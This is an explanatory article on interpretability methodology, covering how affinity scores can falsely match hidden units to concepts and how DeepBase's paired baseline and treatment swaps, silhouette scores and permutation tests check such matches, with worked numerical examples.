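# Testing by input perturbation whether a hidden unit responds to a hypothesised concept

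## Why can a hidden unit match a concept that it does not respond to?

Input perturbation is a method for testing what a part of a neural network responds to. To test whether a part detects conjunctions, for example, a researcher edits sentences, sometimes removing a conjunction and sometimes replacing it with another, and compares how much the part's output changes in each case. The method belongs to interpretability, the field of machine learning that tries to describe in human terms what goes on inside trained networks. Much work in that field relies on a less demanding procedure, which is to run the network over a large dataset and look for parts whose output rises and falls with the concept. That procedure can pick out a part that responds to something else, so input perturbation is used to check its results.

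### Units, labels and scores

A neural network computes its output through layers of simple numerical operations, and each layer passes a long list of numbers to the next. A hidden unit is any internal part of the network that produces one number for each position in the input, such as a character, a word or an image patch. It can be a single neuron, a channel in an image network (which applies one pattern detector across the whole picture), or a feature of a sparse autoencoder (a separate network trained to rewrite a model's internal numbers as a few active components). The number at each position is the unit's activation there, and the unit "fires" where its activation is high.

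To compare activations with a concept, a researcher must express the concept as numbers too. *DeepBase* (Sellam, Lin and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "hypothesis function" for a program or annotation that labels every input symbol. Its running example is a network that completes SQL database queries character by character. A hypothesis function for the SQL keyword SELECT outputs 1 for each of the keyword's six characters and 0 for every other character, so the query "SELECT 1 FROM a" becomes six ones followed by zeros. Labels can also take other values. For example, a hypothesis function for counting could output the number of characters so far.

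An affinity score then measures how closely a unit's activations follow the labels over the whole dataset. Researchers commonly compute it in three ways.

Pearson's correlation uses the two lists directly. It takes the average of activation times label, subtracts the product of the two averages, and divides by the product of the two standard deviations. The result is 1 when the lists rise and fall in perfect proportion and 0 when they have no linear relation.

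Intersection over union (the Jaccard index) requires a yes-or-no value at every position, so the researcher first sets an activation threshold above which the unit counts as firing. The score is the number of positions where the unit fires and the concept is present, divided by the number where the unit fires, the concept is present, or both.

To score many units together, the researcher trains a simple classifier, often logistic regression, to predict the label from the activations of a whole layer. The group's score is how well the classifier predicts the label on data not used in training. The weight it gives a unit can serve as that unit's own score.

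### A false match in numbers

In an invented example, a dataset has 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Of these, 100 carry the concept "conjunction" and 100 directly follow a comma. Because writers often put a comma before "and" or "but", 90 tokens belong to both groups.

| | Follows a comma | Does not follow a comma | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other word | 10 | 890 | 900 |
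| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

"Follows a comma" is here a correlated feature, a property that occurs together with the concept in the data and could be what the unit responds to instead. A hidden unit might have activation 1 after a comma and 0 everywhere else, regardless of which word comes next. Its correlation with "conjunction" is calculated as follows.

- Activation times label is 1 on 90 tokens, so its average is 90/1,000 = 0.09.
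- Each list has an average of 0.1, and the product of the averages is 0.01.
- The difference is 0.09 − 0.01 = 0.08.
- Each list has a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3, and the product of the two is 0.09.
- The correlation is 0.08/0.09 = 0.89.

The other scores look just as good. Intersection over union is 90/110, or 0.82. A classifier that labels a token a conjunction whenever this unit fires is right on 980 of the 1,000 tokens, even though the unit need not respond to conjunctions.

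A unit that does respond to conjunctions could also score 0.89 if it missed ten of them and fired by mistake on ten other words. If these errors fell on the same 20 tokens, the two units would have identical activations over the whole dataset. Their activations would differ only on text where commas and conjunctions appeared without each other more often.

### Why a better metric does not help

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the clearest account of how much a sharper measure than the correlation coefficient can help. It covers the evaluations from 19 earlier studies. Some researchers showed people the images that activated a unit most strongly and asked whether a description fitted. Others used images with every pixel labelled, or had a language model guess activations from a description. Despite these differences, almost all of the evaluations reduce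 to a score s(a, c), where a is the list of the unit's activations over the dataset and c is the list of concept labels. They differ in the choice of s, in who or what supplies c, in whether an entry stands for a pixel, a token or a whole input, and in the dataset.

If two concepts have the same labels on every item of the dataset, then the list of labels c is the same for both, and so is the score s(a, c), whatever function s is. Suppose that every query in a collection begins with SELECT and that the word occurs nowhere else. Then "belongs to the keyword SELECT" and "is among the first six characters" have identical labels, and a unit that responds only to position gets a perfect score as a keyword detector. Oikarinen and colleagues describe the purpose of an explanation as approximating the function from inputs to the unit's activation. That function covers every possible input, but the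 lists a and c cover only the inputs in the dataset.

The choice of s still matters, because some metrics can score a wrong concept as highly as the right one even when the data contain the answer. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a unit that fires only on the three pets. They define recall as the share of firing inputs that carry the concept, so "animal" has a recall of 1, the same as the correct answer, "pet". Precision, the share of concept inputs on which the unit fires, is 1 for "pet" but also for "dog" and "cat". Only "pet" has an intersection over union of 1.

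They turned the example into two tests. The missing-labels test takes the right concept for a unit and deletes half of the concept's labels at random, making it too narrow. The extra-labels test adds labels at random until the concept covers about twice as many items, making it too broad. A sound metric should give the damaged concept a lower score in both tests. The researchers rescaled every metric to run from 0 to 1 and counted a score as lower if it fell by more than 0.001. They ran the tests on units from eight settings in image and language models, and on simulated units that match a concept perfectly. To pass, a metric had to give a lower score for more than 90% of units in every test. The table gives the share of real units for which each metric's score fell.

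| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | yes |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% | yes |
| F1 score (harmonic mean of precision and recall) | 93.7% | 99.8% | yes |
| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | no |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |
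| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | no |
| Correlation on top-and-random samples | 87.8% | 60.3% | no |

Thirteen of the 18 metrics did not pass, usually because concepts are rare. When a concept is present on one input in a thousand, a metric such as accuracy depends almost entirely on the 999 inputs where it is absent, and doubling the number of inputs labelled with the concept barely changes the score. The last row of the table covers a common shortcut, scoring a unit on 25 of its most strongly activating inputs and 25 random ones. Correlation passes on a uniform sample of the data but fails on this one, because half the sample comes from inputs on which the unit fires, so it includes few of the labels added to other inputs.

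Correlation also did best in another comparison, which used units whose function the researchers already knew, such as those in the final layer of an image classifier. It is therefore a good choice of s. The unit that fires after commas scored 0.89 on this measure.

Oikarinen and colleagues call passing their tests a necessary but not sufficient condition for a reliable metric. The tests can miss a metric's failure on correlated features because they damage the labels at random, which makes the right and wrong concepts disagree on many items in the dataset, so a good metric scores them differently. They discuss spurious correlations as a case of a description that is too broad, where every input that excites the unit carries the concept, but the concept also occurs on inputs that leave the unit inactive. A metric can reveal this only if the dataset contains such inputs. The comma example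 has ten of them, and the SELECT example has none. Even with those ten, the researcher has to think of commas, because a metric can rank only the hypotheses it is given. If "follows a comma" were among them, it would score 1.0 and beat "conjunction".

### A case from a language model

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) give real examples in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. They studied 36 sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, an open language model from Google. Each autoencoder had between about 4,000 and 65,000 hidden units. The inputs were the 168,964 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary that consist only of English letters, and the concepts were the 26 possible first letters. For each letter, the researchers chose the most specific unit that fired on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with that letter.

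Most of these units are not first-letter detectors, although they look like them. In only 5% of the 936 combinations of autoencoder and letter did at least 70% of the unit's tokens begin with the letter and at least 70% of the letter's tokens activate the unit. The most common result, at 55%, was a unit that fired on nearly all the letter's tokens but on 2.7 times as many tokens in total. The unit for "b", for example, also fires on "getBean" and "listBox". Zhang and colleagues conclude that such units respond to something like "the letter near the start", which coincides with "begins with the letter" often enough for the two to be confused. For "b", a rule in words scored 0.93 on a held-out sample but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. The sample contained fixed numbers of tokens from each group instead of their true proportions, which favoured broad rules. The score for the same unit can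 therefore change a lot with the make-up of the data.

In the same study, Zhang and colleagues pooled 269,580 units from all the autoencoders, leaving out those that fired on fewer than 30 tokens or on more than half of all tokens. They called one unit the child of another if at least 70% of the tokens that activate it also activate the other. A unit's activation depends on the product w·x, where w is its encoder row, a list of weights, and x is the vector of Gemma's internal numbers. The encoder rows of a child and the broader unit above it were nearly orthogonal, meaning that their product was close to zero, although one would expect them to be similar. Zhang and colleagues attribute the overlap in activating tokens to the way the data are distributed.

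Over a dataset, the covariance of w₁·x and w₂·x is w₁ᵀΣw₂, where Σ is the covariance matrix of x. If x varied equally and independently in all directions, Σ would be a multiple of the identity matrix, and orthogonal weight rows would give a covariance of zero. When x varies much more along some directions than others, two units with orthogonal rows can fire together on that dataset because both rows overlap with the same high-variance direction.

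The result rules out similar weights in the autoencoder as the cause. But because the vectors x are produced by Gemma's earlier layers, it does not separate the effect of regularities in the vocabulary from that of those layers. The inputs were also single tokens after a short, fixed kind of prompt, so only properties of spelling and word meaning could show up.

Nesting is also weak evidence of related meaning unless the broader unit is fairly specific. In a sample of 40 pairs where the broader unit fired on under 1% of tokens, 70% passed a test of whether the child unit's concept was a kind of the broader unit's concept, as Reuters is a kind of news media. Where the broader unit fired on over 10% of tokens, only 3% of 37 pairs passed, and 87% of all child units are nested under a unit that broad.

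### Matches by chance

A match caused by a correlated feature will recur on any similar dataset. False matches also arise by chance when an analysis makes many comparisons. Sellam and colleagues note that an analysis can easily involve more than 100,000 pairs of units and hypotheses, and that searching these for the highest scores will produce false positives. If a researcher accepted every result with a p-value below 0.05, about 5,000 of 100,000 pairs would pass even if none had a real association.

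Other sciences met the problem earlier. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) refers to a 2009 study in which Craig Bennett, Michael Miller and George Wolford put a dead salmon in a brain scanner. They found spots of apparent activity because they had deliberately not corrected for running thousands of tests at once. A standard remedy is the procedure that Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995. It sorts the p-values and sets a stricter threshold when there are more tests, to limit the expected share of false findings among those accepted.

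Such a correction needs a p-value for each pair. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), on models of tabular data, derives one from the null hypothesis that no unit has a special association with any concept. The method uses mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For each concept, it computes the share of units that have at least as much mutual information with the concept as the unit being tested. A small share means a large "surprisal". The unit's selectivity for a concept is its surprisal for that concept divided by its total surprisal over all C concepts. Under the null hypothesis, the probability of a selectivity of s or more is (1 − s)^(C−1). With 20 concepts, a unit that has half its total surprisal on one of them has a p-value of 0.5¹⁹, or about two in a million. Among 100,000 pairs, one would expect about 0.2 such results by chance.

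The derivation assumes that a unit's surprisals for different concepts are independent, which is false when features are correlated. If "conjunction" and "follows a comma" are both on the list, the comma unit has a high surprisal for both, and its selectivity is split between them. If only "conjunction" is on the list, all of the unit's selectivity is attributed to "conjunction".

No correction for the number of tests would remove that match either, because the overlap is far larger than chance would produce. Two unrelated sets of 100 tokens among 1,000 would share about ten, but the comma unit shares 90 tokens with the conjunctions.

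## How are the edits made and compared?

A researcher can separate two correlated features by writing text in which only one of them changes. For example, replacing "and" in "He called, and she answered" with a word that is not a conjunction leaves the comma in place, so the invented unit that fires after commas keeps its activation of 1. The activation of a unit that responded to conjunctions would change.

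This idea appeared in 2018 in two sentences of the description of a system called Luigi. Much the same research group, mostly at Columbia University, then developed it into a procedure, with formulas, for DeepBase.

### Luigi's two verification modes

*I Like the Way You Think!* (Sellam, Lin and colleagues, 2018) describes Luigi, a tool for finding units in recurrent neural networks that follow hypothesis functions. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. In one demonstration, the researchers trained a network with 128 hidden units to predict the next character in the source code of Linux, an operating system written mostly in C. They then ran the network on a different part of the code and correlated its activations with the outputs of dozens of hypothesis functions. About a dozen units matched common structures in the code.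 Unit 53 appeared to detect comments, which are notes for human readers placed between /* and */, and unit 127 parentheses.

Sellam and colleagues warn that such a correlation does not guarantee that a unit has learned the hypothesis function. They describe two "verification modes" for checking whether it has.

In one mode, the researcher edits the dataset so that the output of the hypothesis function under test changes while the outputs of the other hypothesis functions stay the same. If the unit "fires across many dataset transformations", Sellam and colleagues count this as further evidence that it has learned the function. "Fires" presumably means that the activation follows the function's output, since otherwise a unit that fires all the time would also qualify. They do not specify how large the change should be and report no results from this mode.

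In the other mode, the researcher forces the unit's activation to a chosen value while sampling a sequence from the network, then runs the hypothesis function on that sequence. For unit 53, this would mean holding the activation at the level it has inside comments and checking whether the network starts to write comments. The unit should trigger the output of its paired function "in isolation", which probably means without triggering the other functions.

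Editing the data tests whether a concept in the input changes the unit, while forcing the activation tests whether the unit changes the network's output. A unit can pass one test and fail the other. For example, unit 53 might follow comments perfectly while the output layer gives its activation almost no weight. DeepBase implements only the input test and leaves ablation, which removes units to see how the output changes, to future work.

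Requiring the other functions to stay the same gives some protection against correlated features. If one of them is "follows a comma", the edit must leave the commas in place, so a unit that responds to commas will not react. But this works only for features that someone has written a function for, and in some collections of functions no edit can meet the requirement. Sellam and colleagues used DeepBase to study a translation model with 36 hypothesis functions, one for each part-of-speech tag in a standard set. Each word has one tag, so a word that stops being a conjunction must get another tag, which changes a second function. Attributes of images are often easier to vary separately, and *AnyBottle* (2026) includes instructions for an AI agent to recolour an image, or change its texture while keeping the outline, and then run the unit again.

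### The paired swaps in DeepBase

Sellam and colleagues presented DeepBase at SIGMOD, a database research conference, in 2019. They describe its verification procedure as a generalisation of occlusion, in which researchers black out patches of an image to see which units react. The procedure changes one symbol at a time. It drops Luigi's requirement about the other hypothesis functions and adds a second edit for comparison.

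Let s₁, …, sₖ be the symbols of an input up to position k, and let h be a hypothesis function that gives them the labels b₁, …, bₖ. The superscripts b and t stand for "baseline" and "treatment", and act(s) is the unit's activation on symbol s. The steps are:

1. Choose an input and a position k. Keep the prefix s₁, …, sₖ₋₁ fixed and record act(sₖ).
2. Make a baseline swap, which replaces sₖ with a different symbol that has the same label: h(s₁, …, sₖ₋₁, sₖᵇ) = (b₁, …, bₖ₋₁, bₖᵇ), where sₖᵇ ≠ sₖ and bₖᵇ = bₖ.
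3. Go back to the original input and make a treatment swap, which replaces sₖ with a symbol that has a different label: h(s₁, …, sₖ₋₁, sₖᵗ) = (b₁, …, bₖ₋₁, bₖᵗ), where sₖᵗ ≠ sₖ and bₖᵗ ≠ bₖ.
4. Compute the two changes in activation, Δₖᵇ = act(sₖᵇ) − act(sₖ) and Δₖᵗ = act(sₖᵗ) − act(sₖ).
5. Repeat with many prefixes and many replacement symbols.
6. Test the null hypothesis that the baseline changes and the treatment changes come from the same distribution.

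Keeping the prefix fixed ensures that any difference in the activations at position k comes from the new symbol. In the simplest recurrent network, the activations at step k are aₖ = σ(w·[sₖ, aₖ₋₁]), where sₖ is the current symbol, aₖ₋₁ the previous activations, w the weights and σ a nonlinear function. The same prefix gives the same aₖ₋₁, so only a change in sₖ can change aₖ. Symbols after position k do not affect aₖ, so the researcher can cut the input off there. The same is true of language models in which each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. In a network that processes the whole input at once, such as an image classifier, the researcher also has to keep everything after the edit unchanged.

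A fixed prefix holds every feature of the preceding text constant, including features nobody has thought of, whereas Luigi's requirement covers only features with a hypothesis function. The comma unit has the same activation whichever word follows the comma, so both of its changes are 0 and it fails the check, despite its correlation of 0.89 with "conjunction". Features of the swapped symbol itself, such as its length, can still change along with the label.

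### A worked example

Sellam and colleagues illustrate the procedure with the sentence "He watched Rick and Morty." and a hypothesis function that detects coordinating conjunctions, such as "and", "or" and "but". The prefix is "He watched Rick" and the symbol to replace is "and". Replacing it with "or" is a baseline swap because the label stays at 1, while replacing it with "chicken" is a treatment swap because the label changes to 0.

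Suppose that a unit has activation 0.90 on "and", 0.85 on "or" and 0.10 on "chicken". The changes are:

- Δᵇ = 0.85 − 0.90 = −0.05
- Δᵗ = 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80

The treatment swap changes the activation 16 times as much as the baseline swap, as expected of a unit that responds to conjunctions. The table compares this unit with three other invented units on the same three words.

| What the unit responds to | "and" | "or" | "chicken" | Δᵇ | Δᵗ |
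|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.80 |
| The word "and" | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.10 | −0.78 | −0.80 |
| Any word after a name | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Words of up to three letters | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.00 | −0.80 |

The check needs a baseline swap to distinguish the conjunction unit from the unit for the word "and". In the treatment swap, "chicken" replaces "and", and the activation of both units falls by 0.80. In the baseline swap, another conjunction replaces "and", and the activation of the "and" unit falls almost as far as before.

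Almost any replacement can change a unit's activation slightly, since the new word has a different spelling and frequency and may fit the sentence less well. The baseline swap measures this effect. When it is subtracted, the activation on the original word cancels out, leaving Δᵗ − Δᵇ = act(sₖᵗ) − act(sₖᵇ). This difference is −0.75 for the conjunction unit and −0.02 for the "and" unit.

A single sentence is not enough, because the outcome depends on which words the researcher uses. If the original word were "but", the baseline word "or" and the treatment word "chicken", the "and" unit's activation would hardly change on either swap. If the baseline word were "and" instead, the activation would rise by about 0.78 on the baseline swap and stay low on the treatment swap.

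### Testing the null hypothesis

Under the null hypothesis, the size of the change does not depend on the kind of swap, so for each prefix the treatment swap has a one-in-two chance of producing the larger change, ignoring ties. The probability that it does so for all of ten independent prefixes is (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. This sign test is one simple way to obtain a p-value. Sellam and colleagues instead measure how far apart the two sets of changes lie with a silhouette score, a standard measure of how well clusters separate.

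The null hypothesis concerns whole distributions, which can differ even when their averages are the same. Suppose half of the original words are conjunctions and half are not. Treatment swaps then remove a conjunction in half the cases and insert one in the other half. A conjunction unit would show changes of about −0.80 and +0.80, which average to zero, as do the changes from baseline swaps that barely affect it. The researcher can avoid this cancellation by comparing the absolute sizes of the changes or by editing only words that carry the concept. In their experiment on the translation model, Sellam and colleagues edited words for which the hypothesis function was not zero.

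A unit can also respond to a concept with a low activation. In the SQL network from the DeepBase paper, one unit's activation appeared to dip at spaces. Replacing a space with a letter should raise that unit's activation. The null hypothesis covers this case too, because it does not specify a direction.

The treatment and baseline changes can also differ for reasons unrelated to the concept. A unit that responds to animal names, for example, would react to "chicken" but not to any conjunction, so its treatment changes would differ from its baseline changes. Such a unit would probably have a low affinity score for conjunctions, and Sellam and colleagues apply the check only to units with high scores. The swaps therefore supplement the affinity score but cannot replace it.

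### The comparison with a randomised trial

Sellam and colleagues call their procedure "akin to randomized control trials". In such a medical trial, researchers randomly assign patients to a drug or a placebo, so that on average the groups differ only in the treatment. The baseline swap resembles the placebo because it also replaces a symbol in the input, but without the change of label that the unit is hypothesised to respond to.

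A network can process the same prefix with both replacements, starting from exactly the same state each time. Differences between inputs therefore cannot bias the comparison, and the researcher does not need to divide the inputs into random groups. In this respect the check is better controlled than a drug trial, because a patient cannot take both the drug and the placebo under identical conditions.

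The comparison with a placebo is looser for the replacement symbols, because the researcher chooses them and the formulas restrict only their labels. Manufacturers make a placebo look like the drug, but "or" and "chicken" differ in length, frequency, part of speech and whether they leave the sentence grammatical. Any of these differences could change a unit's activation. The unit that responds to words of up to three letters, in the last row of the table, passes the check because the replacement words differ in length.

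Choosing the words at random would solve only part of the problem. If the researcher drew each baseline word from all conjunctions and each treatment word from all other words, the peculiarities of "chicken" would average out, but conjunctions would still be shorter and more common than other words, so the short-word unit would still pass. The researcher can't randomly assign words to be conjunctions, as a trial randomly assigns patients to receive a drug, because being a conjunction is a property of the word itself. The researcher can instead match the words on the suspected feature, here length. With "hen" in place of "chicken", the short-word unit would stay at 0.90 and fail the check.

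There are also only six baseline replacements for "and", since English has seven coordinating conjunctions by the usual count, but there are many thousands of treatment replacements. Adding more sentences does not make up for having few words, because a thousand sentences in which "or" and "chicken" replace "and" would show that the result holds in many contexts but would still compare only three words.

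### Concepts that a single swap cannot test

The procedure requires a symbol that keeps the label and another that changes it. For some hypothesis functions, one of them does not exist.

| Hypothesis function | Baseline swap | Treatment swap |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating conjunction | "and" to "or" | "and" to "chicken" |
| Parenthesis | "(" to ")" | "(" to a digit |
| Character in the keyword SELECT | none | "S" to "X" |
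| Number of characters so far | any other character | none |
| Inside a comment | one letter to another | none, except at the comment's edges |

Replacing any letter of SELECT with a different letter destroys the keyword, so every swap changes the label. If a unit's activation falls when "X" replaces "S", the researcher cannot tell whether the unit responds to the keyword or to the letter. To get a baseline, the researcher could test a broader hypothesis, such as "any SQL keyword", and exchange whole keywords. That edit changes several characters at once, so characters after the first changed one no longer have the same prefix.

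A counting function's label depends only on position, so no replacement can change it. Sellam and colleagues found a unit in the translation model that appeared to track sentence length, and testing it would require inserting or deleting words.

Luigi's comment unit would be hard to test for a similar reason. The label of a letter in the middle of a comment depends on the opening /*, so replacing the letter leaves the label unchanged. To change the label, the researcher would have to edit the /*, which is part of the prefix. Luigi's broader instruction to alter the dataset allows this edit, but DeepBase's formulas do not.

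The formulas also require the labels before position k to stay the same. Many of DeepBase's hypothesis functions come from parsers, which analyse the grammatical structure of a whole sequence, so an edit near the end can change labels near the beginning. For example, if a digit replaces a closing parenthesis, the characters before it no longer lie inside a complete pair. Researchers using such a function should run it again on every edited input and discard the edits that change earlier labels.

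### Correlated features and chance matches

Luigi has verification modes because correlation is weak evidence, whereas Sellam and colleagues justify DeepBase's procedure by the risk of false positives from multiple testing. Different parts of the procedure help with these two problems.

The controlled edit helps separate the hypothesised concept from correlated features. Commas and conjunctions tend to appear together, so the treatment swap changes the conjunction and leaves the comma in place.

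Fresh measurements are enough to guard against chance matches. A unit that reached the top of a long list by luck is unlikely to do as well on inputs that were not used to select it. The edited inputs are new, but the original inputs may come from the dataset that produced the affinity scores. A lucky unit's activation on those conjunctions may be unusually high and so tend to fall after any replacement. The baseline swap corrects for this because the same original activation enters both Δᵇ and Δᵗ.

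*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* draws a similar distinction for the whole field. It attributes interpretability's difficulties to problems more fundamental than the number of comparisons, and argues that researchers should treat their claims as statistical claims about causes. DeepBase's swaps partly meet this standard because they change the input and measure the effect on the unit.

They do not remove the need to correct for multiple tests. In one layer of the translation model, for example, a classifier selected 62 units as detectors of coordinating conjunctions, and a researcher who checked each unit separately would need to correct for the 62 tests. Sellam and colleagues say that a full treatment of multiple testing is beyond the scope of their paper.

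## How is the result scored, and is it right when the answer is known?

Sellam and colleagues summarise the baseline and treatment changes in a single number, the silhouette score. They also tried the procedure on a small network in which they had trained some units to follow a chosen hypothesis function, so they knew roughly which units it should confirm.

### The silhouette score

The score comes from cluster analysis, which sorts data points into groups of similar points. Rousseeuw (1987), in *Silhouettes*, introduced it as an aid for judging such groups. Each point gets a score of

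s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the point's average distance to the other points in its own group and b is its average distance to the points in the other group. A score near 1 means that the point lies much closer to its own group, and a negative score means that it lies closer to the other one. The score of the whole set is the average over all points.

Suppose a researcher tests a unit on three prefixes. The baseline changes are −0.05, 0 and 0.05, and the treatment changes are −0.85, −0.80 and −0.75. The researcher calculates the score for the point −0.05 as follows.

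- Its distances to the other two baseline changes are 0.05 and 0.10, so a = 0.075.
- Its distances to the treatment changes are 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70, so b = 0.75.
- The score is (0.75 − 0.075)/0.75 = 0.90.

The other five points score between 0.90 and 0.94, and the average is 0.92. An average above 0.7 is strong by a common rule of thumb, but that rule was made for groups that a clustering program found by looking for separation. In the check, the kind of swap determines the groups in advance, and a unit that reacts to both kinds alike should score about 0.

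When a is smaller than b, the formula simplifies to 1 − a/b, so the score depends only on the ratio of the two distances. *Some silhouette-based graphics for clustering interpretation* (Trauwaert, Rousseeuw and Kaufman, 1989) also describes silhouettes as based on the ratio between a cluster's tightness and its separation from other clusters. A ratio leaves out some information a researcher needs, as five invented units illustrate. The last column gives the average treatment change minus the average baseline change.

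| Unit | Baseline changes | Treatment changes | Silhouette score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: responds to conjunctions | −0.05, 0, 0.05 | −0.85, −0.80, −0.75 | 0.92 | −0.80 |
| B: reacts to the wrong swap | −0.85, −0.80, −0.75 | −0.05, 0, 0.05 | 0.92 | +0.80 |
| C: like A but 1,000 times weaker | −0.00005, 0, 0.00005 | −0.00085, −0.00080, −0.00075 | 0.92 | −0.0008 |
| D: rises or falls | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −0.80, −0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.38 | 0 |
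| E: varies with the prefix | −0.40, 0, 0.40 | −0.60, −0.20, 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

Units A and B have the same score because exchanging the labels of the two groups leaves every distance unchanged. The score therefore does not show which swap changed the unit more, so the researcher has to look at the changes themselves. For example, a unit that responds to words beginning with "a" would behave like B if the researcher replaced "and" with "or" as the baseline and with "apple" as the treatment.

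For unit D, some treatment swaps remove a conjunction and others insert one. Every treatment swap changes the unit's activation by 0.80 and no baseline swap changes it, but the score is only 0.38 because treatment changes in opposite directions are farther from each other than from the baseline changes. Using the absolute sizes of the changes raises the score to 1.

For unit E, the treatment change is exactly 0.20 lower than the baseline change at all three prefixes. The score is negative because the changes vary by more than 0.20 from prefix to prefix. This variation is expected because both changes at a prefix contain the same original activation. Subtracting the baseline change from the treatment change at each prefix removes the variation and leaves −0.20 each time.

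### Permutation tests and effect sizes

A high silhouette score can also arise by chance, especially with few swaps. If a unit reacted in the same way to both kinds of swap, three baseline and three treatment changes would still fall into two groups without any overlap one time in ten. A permutation test gives a p-value for such a result. For unit A, it works like this:

1. Choose a statistic, such as the average baseline change minus the average treatment change. Its value is 0.80.
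2. Pool the six changes and divide them into two groups of three in every possible way. There are 6!/(3! × 3!) = 20 ways.
3. Calculate the statistic for each of the 20 splits.
4. Count the splits whose statistic is at least as large as the real one, and divide by 20.

Only the real split reaches 0.80, and the next largest value is 0.33. The one-sided p-value is 1/20 = 0.05, the smallest possible with six changes. A two-sided test also counts the mirror image of the real split and gives 0.10. A test that uses the silhouette score as its statistic also gives 0.10, because the mirror image has the same score. With ten changes of each kind there are 184,756 splits, and the smallest one-sided p-value is about five in a million.

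This version of the test treats all six changes as interchangeable, regardless of which prefix each came from. A paired version swaps the labels "baseline" and "treatment" only within a prefix. Three prefixes allow 2³ = 8 arrangements, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.125, and the researcher needs at least five prefixes to get below 0.05. With enough prefixes, the paired test detects a unit like E, whose two sets of changes overlap when pooled.

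The p-value depends on the number of swaps as well as on the unit's response, so the researcher should also report an effect size. One option is to divide the difference in the last column of the table by the standard deviation of the unit's activation on ordinary text. If that standard deviation is 0.3, as it was for the unit that fires after commas, the treatment swap lowers unit A's activation by 2.7 standard deviations more than the baseline swap does. For unit C, with the same standard deviation, the figure is 0.003, although both units have the same silhouette score and p-value. Cohen's d, the usual standardised effect size, divides the difference by the spread within the two groups of changes and is 16 for both units, so it would not distinguish them either.

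For the 62 conjunction units in the translation model, the simplest correction for multiple tests divides 0.05 by 62, which gives a threshold of 0.0008. With six swaps of each kind, the smallest p-value the pooled test can give is 1/924, or 0.0011, which is too large to pass. Seven of each kind are enough, because they lower the smallest possible p-value to 1/3,432, or 0.0003.

### What a comparison with random units adds

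A small p-value means that the two kinds of swap affect a unit differently, but that may be true of most units, since "chicken" differs from "and" in more than its label. Sellam and colleagues therefore apply the same swaps to as many randomly chosen units as there are selected ones. In the translation model, they did this for determiners (such as "the"), coordinating conjunctions and possessive pronouns. For all three, the selected units separated the two kinds of swap better than the random units did.

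The comparison is less useful when a large part of the network responds to the concept. In the same layer of the translation model, the classifier selected 372 of 500 units as verb detectors and only 9 as punctuation detectors. Any random set of 372 units from that layer would share at least 244 with the verb detectors, so the two sets would have similar scores even if the verb detectors were genuine.

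### A network with trained units

For most units in a network, nobody knows the right answer against which to compare the result of the check. Sellam and colleagues got around this by training a recurrent network with 16 hidden units and pushing four of them towards a hypothesis function. The network's main task was to predict the next character in strings of nested parentheses. Its training minimised a loss, a number measuring how wrong the network is, with two parts:

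g_M = w × g_h + (1 − w) × g_T

Here g_T is the error in predicting the next character, and g_h is an auxiliary loss that grows as the four units' activations depart from the hypothesis function's labels. Sellam and colleagues set the weight w to 0.5 by default, and also tried other weights and other numbers of trained units.

The strings are based on a language from *LSTMVis* (2016), a tool for displaying the activations of recurrent networks. Digits in the strings give the nesting level, meaning the number of parentheses open at that point, which is at most 4. One example is 0(1(2((44)))). The grammar builds a string by starting with the symbol r₀ and replacing symbols until none of the r's is left:

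- For levels i from 0 to 3, rᵢ becomes either i rᵢ or (rᵢ₊₁).
- At level 4, r₄ becomes either 4 r₄ or nothing.

To produce the example, r₀ becomes 0r₀, then 0(r₁), then 0(1r₁), then 0(1(r₂)), and so on down to level 4, where the grammar adds two 4s and stops.

After training, Sellam and colleagues ran DeepBase on the network. They fitted a logistic regression to all 16 activations with L1 regularisation, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights and sets many of them to zero. They then selected the units with weights above 15. This threshold is demanding, because at a weight of 15, raising the activation by 0.1 multiplies the predicted odds of the concept by e^1.5, or about 4.5. They applied the swaps to the selected units and to an equal number of random ones.

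The selected units need not be the four trained ones. A concept visible in the current character might need only one unit, and the penalty would then remove the others. Sellam and colleagues call the trained units a weak form of ground truth. A trained unit may also detect a correlated feature instead of the concept, because the auxiliary loss rewards units only for matching the labels on the training strings.

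They tested three hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Baseline swap | Treatment swap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The character is a parenthesis | "(" to ")", or the reverse | "(" to a number | Selected units separated better than random units |
| The current nesting level | not specified | not specified | Selected units did no better than random units |
| The nesting level is 4 | 4 to another number | 4 to "(" | No distinguishable difference between the changes |

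For the parenthesis hypothesis, the changes for the selected units formed two clear clusters in a plot that places similar values near each other, while the changes for random units overlapped. The selected units had higher silhouette scores at every weight w, and the results were similar for different numbers of trained units. Sellam and colleagues present the scores only in plots, without p-values, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge. Still, the check gave the right answer for a simple concept that the researchers had trained the units to follow.

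Sellam and colleagues explain the result for the nesting level by saying that this hypothesis is nearly identical to the network's task. The network has to keep track of the level to predict the next character, so units outside the trained four probably carry information about it too. Random units would then react to the swaps about as much as selected ones. A random set of four from the 16 units would also contain one trained unit on average, unless the researchers excluded the trained units.

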